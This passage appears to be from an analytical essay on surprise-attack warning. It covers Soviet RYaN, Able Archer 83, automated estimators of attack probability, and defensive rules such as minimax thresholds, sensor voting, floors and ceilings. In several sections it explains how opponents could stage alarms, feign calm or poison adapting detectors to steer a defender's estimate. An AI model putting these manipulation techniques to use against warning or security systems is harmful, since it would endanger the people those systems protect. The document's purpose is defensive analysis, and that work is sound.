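The Soviet Union was meanwhile building a system to detect preparations for a surprise attack. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent some of its foreign posts a list of signs to watch for. RYaN's planners were interested in unusually full parking lots at government offices, large blood drives, officials abruptly leaving dinners, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections. The Warsaw Pact services settled on a final list of 292 items only in 1986.

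Suppose a defender watches for 292 independent signs, each present on 2% of quiet days and 4% of days before an attack. On a quiet day, about six will be present. Each of these doubles the odds of attack, so a defender who counts only the signs that are present will wrongly multiply the odds by 64. Each of the 286 absent signs lowers the odds by about 2%, and together they divide the odds by more than 360. Counting all 292 signs therefore cuts the odds of attack by more than four-fifths.

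KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. They had less reason to report reassuring signs, such as a half-empty parking lot. An opponent could easily alarm leaders who relied on such reports, and the reports could also alarm them without an opponent's help. In 1990, a panel that advises the US president on intelligence described such a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders asked for more reports and then became more worried by them.

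Miles doubts that the cycle had much effect, because in 1983 RYaN was a research project. Its developers wanted computers to weigh the signs together, which would have avoided the counting error above, but they had not decided how to do this. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called the work a "burdensome waste of time".

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and NATO escalated to nuclear strikes. Nobody intended to alarm Moscow, and President Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise so that it would look like a rehearsal. If it did cause a scare, the Soviets misread a genuine exercise.

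Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that it did. He recalled a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases and suggested that preparations for a first strike had begun. Some Soviet missile bases raised their readiness, as did some air units in East Germany and Poland. The suspicion was plausible, since the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. The 1990 panel concluded that American actions might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that spent twelve years getting the report released, said it showed that the war scare was real. Soviet documents that the Archive published later, including a speech Yuri Andropov gave as head of the KGB, indicate that some senior officials feared a Western strike under cover of the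 autumn exercises.

Miles studied East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and reached the opposite conclusion about Able Archer. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak intelligence report gave the exercise barely more than a page. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war, and Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear release channels and believed they would recognize a real order. Soviet leaders held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but the first Politburo meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would be odd if it suspected that the exercise concealed an attack. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram, and Miles thinks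 Gordievsky probably misread a routine report of rumors.

The evidence against a near-war that week is better than the evidence for one, but it is easy to conclude too much from it, and the KGB's archive is still mostly closed. Miles also points to the false satellite alarm of 26 September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed without challenge from the General Staff. He argues that commanders who really feared a surprise attack would not have accepted Petrov's judgment so readily.

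Soviet leaders could have been deeply worried about war in 1983 and still have seen nothing special in one alarm or one exercise. A leader who put the chance of an American first strike at 8% a year would have been very frightened, and with reason. But that is about one in 100,000 per hour, and at that prior an alarm from the imaginary sensor has only a 9% chance of being real. Petrov's satellite was new and he distrusted it, so his figure should have been lower still. The documents about general fear are therefore consistent with the calm reports on Able Archer.

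Washington also questioned whether the Soviet fear was feigned. Moscow was trying to stop the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe, and frightened Western voters would have helped. According to an official editorial note published by the National Security Archive, American analysts disagreed at the time, and some thought Soviet propaganda conveyed more anxiety than Moscow felt. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence treated Soviet military activity as a controlled show of strength.

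During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert status and advised against raising American readiness to match. His advice mattered whichever view is right. If American forces had raised their readiness, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations in the middle of a simulated nuclear war, a situation the Defense Intelligence Agency had feared in 1969.

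### Whether anyone has caused a false nuclear alarm on purpose

No public document describes a case in which an opponent deliberately caused a false alarm in a nuclear warning system. The serious false alarms whose causes are known were accidents, such as the moonrise over Greenland in 1960 and the faulty chip in 1980. In November 1979, American test data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays by mistake. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance, and the warning reached President Yeltsin.

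The American flights of the early 1980s come closest, since they deliberately provoked the Soviets into switching on radars and putting units on alert. But the radars were detecting real aircraft, and the flights targeted the air defense system, not the missile warning system.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attacker would want the alarm to look like a technical fault, and a victim that discovered the truth would have reason to keep quiet about how the attacker got in. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year from 1977 to 1983 to evaluate possible missile launches, and public accounts explain only the most serious ones. Nuño and Standley described a method of secretly causing false alarms in advance so that crews stop believing them. Such alarms would more likely be among these minor events than among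 the famous ones.

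## When software updates the attack rate

In the cases so far, people revised the estimated chance of attack. A program can also revise it from a stream of data, faster than a staff officer and without tiring. Because the program follows a fixed rule, an opponent who learns the rule can calculate beforehand how an event will change the estimate. Militaries publish very little about such programs, and most of the evidence on how an opponent can manipulate them comes from computer security.

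### A running average of recorded attacks

One simple rule is a running average. After each period the program computes

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.05\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if somebody recorded an attack in that period and 0 if not. Starting from 1%, 45 quiet periods bring the estimate down to $0.01 \times 0.95^{45}$, or about 0.1%. A single period recorded as an attack lifts it from 1% to about 6%, and it then takes about 35 quiet periods to get back to 1%.

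With a weight of 0.05, the estimate depends mostly on about the last twenty periods. The counting defender from the section on staged alerts never discards old cases, so each quiet case matters less than the one before. If a counting estimate of 1% carried the weight of twenty cases, it would fall to 0.1% only after 180 quiet ones. Programmers use running averages because conditions change and old data become misleading, but a rule that quickly discounts old data is also easier for an opponent to manipulate.

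The opponent can lower the estimate just by staying quiet. Staged alerts speed this up if the program updates once per alert instead of once per period, because 45 staged alerts then lower the estimate as much as 45 quiet periods. To raise the estimate, the opponent needs only a minor incident that somebody will record as an attack. A long peace beforehand does little to keep the new estimate low. One recorded attack raises an estimate of 0.1% to 5.1%, almost as high as if it had started at 1%.

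The result also depends on who fills in $x$. The Israeli army recorded the Passover 2023 alert as a false alarm, so it would have entered the program as a zero even if it had stopped an attack.

### Inferring the rate from unlabelled alarms

Often nobody knows which alarms were real. A program can still estimate the attack rate if it knows the detector's error rates. If attacks occur in a share $a$ of periods, the detector alarms in a share $A = ad + (1-a)f$ of them, where $d$ and $f$ are its alarm rates with and without an attack, as in the alarm game. Solving for $a$ gives

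$$a = \frac{A-f}{d-f}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, false alarms alone would produce an alarm rate of 1%, so at that rate the program infers no attacks. If an opponent stages enough alarms to raise the rate to 3%, the program infers attacks in 0.02/0.89, or 2.2%, of periods, although there have been none.

The same staged alarms push the two estimates in opposite directions. After 45 periods without an attack, the running average has dropped from 1% to 0.1%, while the alarm-rate formula gives 2.2% for as long as the staging continues. This detector's likelihood ratio is 90, so after the next alarm a defender who uses the running average puts the chance of attack at 8%, and one who uses the formula puts it at 67%. An opponent who stages alarms to lull the defender before a real attack needs to know which rule the defender uses, because staged alarms make a defender who uses the formula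 more alert.

Many programs learn the false alarm rate from their own logs. A third possibility is that such a program attributes the extra alarms to a noisier detector and raises $f$ to 3%. The inferred attack rate then stays at zero, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 90 to 30. If the defender has a 1% prior from some other source, the next alarm raises the chance of attack to 23% instead of 48%. The defender can't tell from the alarm count alone whether attacks increased, the detector got worse, or the adversary staged the alarms.

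The formula can also miss real attacks. If the detector has improved so that $f$ is really 0.5%, but the program still uses the old value, attacks in 0.56% of periods would keep the alarm rate at 1%, and the program would estimate that there were none.

Statisticians call this problem label shift. The standard example is a model trained to recognize a disease in one hospital and then used in another, where the disease is more common but looks the same. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the many-class version of the formula. The program counts how often it predicted each class, then corrects these frequencies with a table of how often it mistakes one class for another.

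*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a popular alternative. The program starts with some prior, calculates a posterior for every case, takes the average of these posteriors as its new prior, and repeats until the number settles. With the 3% alarm rate and a starting prior of 1%, the estimate rises to 1.5%, 1.9% and 2.1% and settles at 2.2%, the same answer as before. The probability that an alarm is real climbs from 48% to 67% without any new data, because each increase in the prior raises the posteriors, which then raise the prior again. The method is sound as long as $d$ and $f$ are right.

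Zhang and colleagues' own method starts with the cases the model classifies most confidently and uses their proportions as the initial prior. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, revising the prior after each one. It outperformed the repeated averaging on two standard sets of images. An opponent facing a program like this would presumably prefer a few very convincing staged alarms to many vague ones, since the most confident cases set the initial prior.

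All of these methods assume that each class looks the same as it did in training. Staged alarms break that assumption by making peaceful periods look like attacks. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, shows that the usual estimator tolerates a small share of contaminated data, and that its performance depends on the size of that share, whatever form the contamination takes. But even a small share can cause an error that is large relative to the rate of a rare event. In the example, staging alarms in 2% of periods causes an error of 2.2 percentage points, which would matter little for a disease that a third of patients have but is far larger than any plausible rate of missile attack. Lecestre leaves a stronger, adversarial kind of contamination to future work.

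### Attackers who know the defender's policy

Security teams cannot look at every alert, so they need a policy for choosing which to inspect. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), Tong, Laszka and colleagues looked for a policy that would hold up even if the attacker knew it. Their attacker sees which alerts are waiting and which ones the team inspected earlier. The attacker also knows the probabilities the team uses to choose among the alerts, but not which ones it will choose.

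In one test, they ran an open-source detector called Suricata on recorded traffic from a small network and multiplied the false alerts by a hundred to imitate a larger organization. This produced about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, of which the defending team could inspect 1,000 in one setting. Suricata ranks its alerts by priority, but the top-priority types alone accounted for about 48,000 of the false alerts. A team that inspected alerts in order of priority would never reach the rest, so it would miss the four of the seven simulated attacks that raised no top-priority alert.

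Tong and colleagues instead trained one program to choose inspections and another to choose attacks, each learning to beat the other's current mix of strategies. The resulting inspection policy did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly across alert types, which did much better than Suricata's ranking. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives. Two older game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse in that test than spreading inspections evenly, because they planned one period at a time while the attacker planned ahead.

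This policy needs no prior. The defender assumes how much effort the attacker can spend, and solving the game gives the frequency of each attack, as it gives the equilibrium attack rate in the alarm game. In the network test, misjudging the attacker's effort increased the defender's losses by only about 5%. The policy does require an estimate of how many false alerts to expect, which the team gets from old logs. Tong and colleagues argue that the few real attacks in the logs have a negligible effect on this estimate, and suggest robust statistical methods for anyone worried about tampering. With 91,800 false alerts every half hour, an attacker would have to add tens of thousands more to change the estimate much.

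Attackers can also mislead a defender through their choice of real targets. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who learn an attacker's preferences by watching its attacks. In one example, a single guard protects two targets, A and B, and the defender loses 1 whenever an attack succeeds. The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. A defender who knows this guards A three-quarters of the time and loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker behaves as though it valued both targets equally, the defender learns to split the guard's time evenly. The attacker then hits A and succeeds half the time. Its average gain doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, and the defender's average loss also doubles.

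Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best deception always leads the defender to the strategy it would have chosen by assuming the worst, which it could have computed without observing any attacks. They ignore losses from the deception while the defender is still learning, which is reasonable for frequent small attacks but not for rare large ones. They also find that a defender that commits in advance to a policy for using what it learns can recover part of what it loses to the deception.

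Of these older models, the one in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) is the closest to a program that updates a prior. Its defender holds a probability that an intruder is present, raises it as alerts accumulate, and acts when it crosses a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability starts at 1%, the threshold is 50%, and an alert is eleven times as likely with an intruder as without. One alert raises the probability to 10% and a second to 55%. An intruder that knows all this can continue until the first alert, then take what it has before a second arrives. Galinkin and colleagues conclude more generally that a fully informed attacker should take what it has whenever its next step might push the probability over the threshold.

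They then tested whether a defender should prepare for such a well-informed attacker. They trained programs to defend a simulated network of 50 computers against ransomware, some against an attacker who saw everything the defender saw and some against one who saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbors. Over 500 test runs, the programs trained against the better-informed attacker did worse on average. They overreacted to false alerts and chose the most expensive measure, wiping and restoring a computer, 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. This may be partly due to the training method, because these programs settled early into limiting their losses and stopped trying ways to remove the attacker. A better method might have avoided this.

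Tong's defenders also assumed a very well-informed attacker but did well, probably because they had a fixed number of inspections, so the assumption could change only where they looked. Galinkin's defenders could respond to a pessimistic assumption by shutting things down. Nuclear warning is more like Galinkin's case, because a pessimistic prior there makes drastic responses more likely.

*ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) describes a more elaborate form of updating, in which a program tracks an intruder's likely position as it moves between parts of a company's network. The program updates the probabilities from alerts, blocks traffic out of suspicious areas, and orders a full clean-up once it estimates that further blocking would be worse than a clean-up. In simulations it ordered fewer unnecessary clean-ups than a detector based on a neural network. But the program takes the rates of true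 and false alerts as known, and the simulated intruder moves according to set probabilities. An intruder who set off false alerts elsewhere in the network to draw the blocking there would violate both assumptions.

Much of this research is at the same stage. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists 26 studies on ranking and sorting alerts and notes that some tested their methods only in simulation.

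### Models that keep adapting after deployment

In test-time adaptation, a program keeps changing the detector itself while using it. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs may adjust its own parameters when it starts receiving foggy ones, without being given the right answers. This changes $d$ and $f$, not the prior, but an opponent can exploit it similarly by supplying some of the inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which a few manipulated inputs substantially degraded such a model's performance for everyone else.

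In the image-classifier experiments in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), an attacker who contributed some of the inputs could make the model misclassify about 90% of the images carrying a particular mark, while its overall predictions looked much as they would have without an attack. A defender who checks a detector by watching its overall alarm rate would not notice such an attack.

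The risk depends on what the attacker can see. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier studies had given attackers unrealistic advantages, such as access to the model's current parameters or to other users' data. Without these, the models were more robust than researchers had believed. They also identified safeguards, including ignoring inputs the model classifies with low confidence and updating the model through a slow running average.

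Updating an estimate of the attack rate more slowly also makes it harder to manipulate. If the running average puts a weight of 0.005 on each new observation instead of 0.05, the estimate takes about 460 quiet periods to fall from 1% to 0.1%, and one recorded attack raises it from 1% only to 1.5%. However, a real increase in attacks also takes about ten times as long to register. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for image models, where filtering every input to suppress manipulation also damages the clean ones.

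### What is public about machine learning in missile warning

The American missile warning system now includes machine learning, according to the company that built part of it. On 23 September 2025 the US Space Force accepted new software called FORGE, which processes data from the infrared warning satellites, for use at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. SciTec (2025) announced that the software had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and dramatically increased the system's sensitivity. Space Systems Command, which buys such systems for the Space Force, did not mention AI when it described the delivery. It credited the software with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. SciTec was advertising, so the extent of the machine learning is unclear, but it is plausible that learned models now help determine what counts as a launch.

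Detecting a launch concerns the likelihood ratio, and neither account mentions a prior. The hardware and software that determine this ratio are both changing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new generation. Space Operations Command, which ran the warning units when FORGE arrived, said that FORGE's development process allows rapid updates. A false alarm rate measured on the old satellites or on last year's software may no longer apply. The greater sensitivity may also have raised that rate, but nobody has published the figures.

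DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks for AI that goes further. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, set a deadline of 24 September 2026 for proposals. The software should combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports, continuously update its models of how weapons perform, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data. It should also produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts or automated workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) links the project to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators have had to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

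The request describes software that does not exist yet, and it does not mention estimating the probability of attack. But a confidence score usually contains a prior even if nobody chose one. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks in effect starts from even odds. Given a signal with a likelihood ratio of 9,900, it would report 99.99% confidence, although a defender with a prior of one in a million should be only 1% confident. Developers often balance the examples in this way when real cases are rare. Tong and colleagues added synthetic frauds to train their fraud detector because fewer than 0.2% of the 284,807 transactions were fraudulent. A model of nuclear attack would have to learn entirely from synthetic cases, and DIU counts the ability to use synthetic data as an advantage.

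Including intelligence reports in the score also makes it possible to count them twice. In NORAD's old formula, strategic intelligence was a separate vote. If software has already used the reports to compute its confidence, an officer who raises the estimate because of them counts them again. The request does ask for transparent reasoning and for records of where the data came from, which would help an officer notice this.

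American policy keeps people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a 2025 statement by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command. Cotton said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

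These rules would not stop a manipulated prior from reaching the person in the loop. An officer who sees "91%" on a screen can't tell whether that figure comes from a strong signal and a low prior or from an ordinary signal and a prior that a feigned crisis has raised a thousandfold.

No country is publicly known to use a program that automatically updates the probability of nuclear attack. This is only weak evidence that none does, because a government would have good reason to hide one. The documents above are also all American. The nearest known precedent is the Soviet RYaN project, which was meant to do something similar but was still at the research stage in 1983.

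### A system that has never seen an attack

A network that produces 91,800 false alerts every half hour produces over four million a day, so its defenders can measure the false alert rate almost exactly and notice changes within hours. They can also replay known attacks to see how the detector responds. Missile warning crews have satellite data on test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. That is enough to teach a program what a launch looks like, but not to estimate how often somebody would attack the United States with nuclear weapons.

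The alarm-rate formula is useless for estimating the rate of very rare attacks. The imaginary missile sensor from the first section alarms in 0.01% of quiet hours, and one attack per million hours would raise its alarm rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. Measuring that increase, even with a margin of error as large as the increase itself, would take about 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

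The formula would still give an answer every year, but false alarms could make it far too high. The sensor averages a little under one false alarm a year. If it raised three, a program using only that year's data would estimate an attack rate of about one in 4,100 per hour, and would put the chance that the next alarm was real at about 71% instead of 1%. Three or more false alarms would occur by chance in about one year in seventeen. An opponent who could cause two extra alarms a year would get the same result far more often. On the company network, two extra alerts among millions would make almost no difference.

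The running average has the opposite problem. Suppose a program updated it once a year with a weight of 0.05, starting from a 1% chance of attack per year, roughly the prior in the first section. After 45 years without an attack, the estimate would fall to 0.1%, and the Defense Support Program lasted longer than that. But the absence of attacks depends partly on the defender's own rule, so the lower estimate would not justify relaxing that rule.

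Some findings from computer security carry over because they don't depend on the number of alerts. An opponent who knows the defender's threshold can keep its preparations just below it. A program that always attributes extra alarms to attacks, or always to a faulty sensor, gives an opponent a predictable way to move the program's estimate of the attack rate. Assuming the worst does more harm when the available responses are drastic.

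The measured gains carry over much less well to missile warning. Tong's policy was 50% better on average in a game with attacks in many periods, where the defender could tolerate losing some of them. Security teams also eventually learn of many attacks they missed and can correct the program. A missile warning crew would probably get no second chance after a missed attack or a launch on a false alarm.

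## Adjustment rules that an opponent can anticipate

An opponent who knows how a defender revises its assumed rate of attack can work out which staged alert, quiet spell or scare will move that estimate the way it wants. A more sophisticated formula of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can learn that one too. Some rules are less vulnerable, either because the opponent gains little by moving the estimate or because knowing the rule gives it a reason not to attack.

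### A threshold that ignores the attack rate

Radar engineers often don't know the prior, which is how likely a target is before the radar picks up a signal. Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture notes on detection, describes a hypothetical adversary who knows which detector the engineer would build for every possible prior and picks the prior that gives the highest average loss. The minimax rule is to build the best detector for that worst prior, which caps the average loss at a known figure whatever the true prior is.

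Suppose a sensor gives one reading an hour. In quiet hours the readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and during an attack the mean is 4. The defender responds to any reading above a threshold. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100. If $p$ is the probability of attack, $\alpha$ the share of quiet hours with a false alarm and $\beta$ the share of attacks that the sensor misses, the average cost per hour is

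$$(1-p)\,\alpha + 100\,p\,\beta.$$

For a fixed threshold, the cost is a straight line in $p$, running from $\alpha$ when attacks never happen to $100\beta$ when they always do. The line is flat when $\alpha = 100\beta$, at a threshold of about 1.03. The cost is then 0.15 however often the opponent attacks.

| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost at 0.1% attack rate | Cost at 1% | Cost at 10% |
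|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack rate of 0.1% | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.013 | 0.082 | 0.78 |
| An attack rate of 1% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Any rate (minimax) | 1.03 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A defender who tunes the threshold to one attack in 1,000 hours incurs less than a tenth of the minimax loss while that estimate is right. If the opponent raises the rate to 10%, the defender incurs five times the minimax loss. The tuned threshold and the minimax rule give the same loss at an attack rate of about 1.9%, so the minimax rule is worth using only if the opponent can push the rate above that.

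Protection against manipulation brings frequent false alarms because the minimax threshold is the one a defender would choose if it expected an attack in about one hour out of three. False alarms would occur in 15% of hours, or three or four times a day, which no nuclear force could accept. For the decision to launch, a mistaken launch is worse than failing to launch during a real attack. If it is ten times worse, the minimax threshold on this sensor is about 2.48, and the defender launches by mistake about once a week. Even a sensor that separates attack from quiet by eight standard deviations would produce a mistaken launch about every twelve years. For starting bomber engines, where a miss is the worse error, that better sensor would raise a little over two false alarms a year, which crews could tolerate.

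The minimax rule also guards against an opponent who may not exist. The defender with the 2.58 threshold still catches 92% of attacks. The attacker in the alarm game gains 1 from an unanswered attack and loses 9 from an answered one, so it would lose about 8 per attack on average. Only an opponent willing to accept any loss to hurt the defender would raise the attack rate to 10% against such a detector. The rule makes most sense for a defender that knows nothing about what its opponent wants.

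Brown and Cox's advice on terrorism was milder, because they wanted to limit the worst loss over a range of attack probabilities rather than over all of them. A defender who is sure that the rate is at most 1% should tune the threshold to 1%, the worst case in that range.

The same reasoning applies to an opponent who disguises the signal instead of changing the attack rate. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a survey, describes how to design a detector for the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart among those the defender considers possible. If the opponent masks its preparations enough to lower the attack reading from 4 to 3, the minimax false alarm rate in the example rises from 15% to 37%.

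### Voting among sensors

Another rule that needs no exact figure for the opponent's behavior is a vote. Hespanha, in *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security*, considers a defender with $N$ equally reliable sensors, of which an attacker may have altered $M$ without the defender knowing which. Unless the defender is almost certain that somebody has tampered with the sensors, it should go with the majority. If each sensor errs with a small probability $e$, the chance of a wrong decision is roughly proportional to

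$$e^{(N+1-2M)/2}.$$

Each altered sensor effectively removes two votes from the defender, because its false vote also cancels an honest one. Five sensors with one altered are about as good as three honest ones.

NORAD's old two-out-of-three formula was a majority vote of this kind. An opponent that feigns a crisis has in effect altered the intelligence vote. Hespanha's formula implies that the remaining protection is about as good as one honest sensor. His result assumes independent errors and even odds of attack beforehand. When attacks are very rare, the defender should require more than a bare majority before doing anything drastic.

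### Floors, ceilings and speed limits

A defender that wants to keep learning from events can limit how far and how fast its prior moves. For example, it can set a floor, a value below which the prior may not fall however long the defender goes without seeing an attack. In the table, a defender that estimates a rate of 0.1% but keeps a floor of 1% uses the middle row. The floor doubles its costs if the estimate is right, and cuts them by about two-thirds if the real rate is 10%.

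A floor on the assumed rate of attack protects against staged alerts and feigned calm. In the counting example, a floor of 6% would have kept the defender responding through the twelfth mobilization, which was the attack. But an opponent that never intends to attack can still do a lot of damage by drilling indefinitely. If each drill costs the opponent 0.05 units and each response costs the defender 1, then after nineteen drills the defender has spent as much as it would save by being ready for a real attack.

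The defender can limit the expense by responding to a random share of the drills, just large enough to deter. In that example the share was about 10%, so the opponent would need about 190 drills to cause the same expense. The floor is still needed because, after a quiet year, the defender might otherwise conclude that even those few responses are a waste.

A ceiling on the prior odds, by contrast, protects against feigned crises. Suppose a defender wants to ensure that one alarm from the imaginary missile sensor can never justify a launch by itself. Launching takes posterior odds of ten to one, and the alarm multiplies the prior odds by 9,900, so the ceiling has to be 10/9,900, or one in 990. The defender then needs a second sensor, however frightening the crisis. If an independent one also raises an alarm, the odds at the ceiling are 99,000 to 1, so the ceiling prevents almost no justified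 launches when both sensors work. It prevents more when a real attacker has disabled one of them.

A defender could apply a floor to its estimated probability of attack when deciding whether to get bombers ready, and a ceiling when deciding whether to launch. It would then be acting on two different probabilities for the same event, which is inconsistent. In effect, this shifts the response thresholds. The justification is that an opponent can influence the estimate and that the two mistakes have enormously different consequences.

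A speed limit restricts how much the prior may change in a given time. One example is the slow running average that Su and colleagues recommend as a safeguard for image classifiers. If the prior odds of a nuclear attack can at most double each day, an opponent needs ten days to raise them from one in a million to one in 1,000. The opponent has to keep up the pretence throughout, but a determined government could do this, since the American alert of October 1969 lasted eighteen days.

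Limits on how fast an estimate can change do the most harm when real evidence arrives late. In the earlier calculation, the evacuation of Soviet families in October 1973 raised the probability of war from 3.3% to 41%, but it began only the day before the attack. A defender whose estimate could at most double each day would have reached 6.6% by the next morning.

Letting the estimate rise quickly but fall slowly avoids that problem and makes the defender hard to lull into complacency. But an opponent can then keep the defender on high alert for most of the year with only an occasional scare. A slow fall only delays a patient opponent. Hamas spent more than a year on its deception, and Sadat had been threatening war for two years.

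### Evidence that is costly to fake

The defender can also be selective about which events change the prior. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) models an attacker who intercepts a user's messages and can alter them before they reach a detector. The attacker incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. When the penalty is very high, the attacker passes the messages on unchanged and the detector works as designed. When it is zero, a detector that doesn't account for tampering catches nothing. A detector that accounts for tampering does better, though not as well as a detector whose messages are never tampered with.

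Many of the signs in the earlier cases, such as scheduling talks or switching on a few dozen phones, took almost no effort to produce. A defender's decision to relax should depend on how much producing a sign would hinder a side that is planning an attack. In May 1973, taking its bridging equipment home from the canal would have hindered Egypt. If Israel had waited for that before lowering its estimate, the quiet of that month would have barely affected the estimate.

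Even a small chance that a signal is faked limits how much a defender can infer from it. Suppose a sign always appears before an attack and on only 0.1% of ordinary days, so its likelihood ratio is 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the opponent is faking it on a given day, the ratio falls to about 20.

An opponent may fake even an expensive signal when enough is at stake. Take the earlier example in which a dispute is worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 with equal probability, and suppose that a signal costs 20 to fake. The opponent will fake it only when the dispute is worth 32. A defender who checks the signal's record will find that it was genuine in five disputes out of six, and will trust it in the one where it is false. Governments do sometimes pay for expensive bluffs. In 1969 the United States flew bombers carrying nuclear weapons over Alaska with no attack planned.

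It is better to discount signs that an attacker could easily fake than to ignore them. Most of the warning signs on the night before 7 October 2023 would have been easy for Hamas to fake, but they were real. A defender that counted only signs that are hard to fake would have had even less reason to wake its soldiers.

The defender can also learn from what the opponent chooses to show. In another of Hespanha's games, the attacker decides which of several sensors the defender sees. Showing an uninformative sensor may put the attacker at a disadvantage, and the defender can take that choice as a strong hint that an attack is under way. Sudden radio silence, like that of the Japanese fleet in 1941, can likewise be evidence of an attack.

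### Constant and random readiness

If readiness never changes with the defender's estimate, the opponent gains nothing by lowering that estimate. When a force is equally ready on holidays, during peace talks and in a crisis, the opponent can't wait for a day when it is less prepared. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 came close to this policy with respect to surprise nuclear attack. According to McDonnell, it kept part of the nuclear force on alert every day and retained the option of launching it promptly.

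McDonnell objected that constant readiness creates its own dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear on the perimeter fence of an air base nearly caused nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An American bomber crashed in Greenland, and if its weapons had exploded, the blast at an American base there would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Even a small daily chance of such an accident adds up over decades.

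Official estimates of the danger change, and an opponent can read about them. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby called a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike. Under constant readiness, an opponent could not infer from such a shift in opinion that the force had relaxed.

A defender needs fewer days of full readiness to deter attacks if it picks those days at random. Suppose it can maintain full readiness on 20% of days. If it saves them all for tense periods, the opponent can attack on a calm day with no risk of meeting a ready defender. If it picks them at random, an attack on any day has a 20% chance of meeting a ready defender, which is enough to deter an opponent that breaks even at 10%. This works even if the opponent knows the 20% figure, provided it cannot see which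 days the defender has picked before committing to an attack. Keeping the days hidden is difficult if an attack takes only hours to prepare and the defender's alert is visible from outside.

The method is weaker when the defender has a fixed budget that the opponent can count. In Von Stengel's model, the inspected side sees each inspection and knows how many remain. Suppose a defender has one month-long alert to use in a year, an alert catches any attack that month, and the attacker's payoffs are again a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. Von Stengel's formula puts the alert in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/21 and in the last month with probability 10/21. The last month's probability is higher because using the alert earlier leaves the rest of the year undefended. An opponent who knows these probabilities waits until the alert has been used, and can then attack without being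 caught in 52% of years. With two alerts the figure is 22%, and with three it is 7%.

A defender without a quota does better. If it calls an alert each month with a separate chance of slightly more than 10%, it uses only about 1.2 alerts a year on average, and no month is safe for an attacker. However, some years will bring three or four alerts, and a finance ministry may prefer a fixed number.

### Keeping the rule secret

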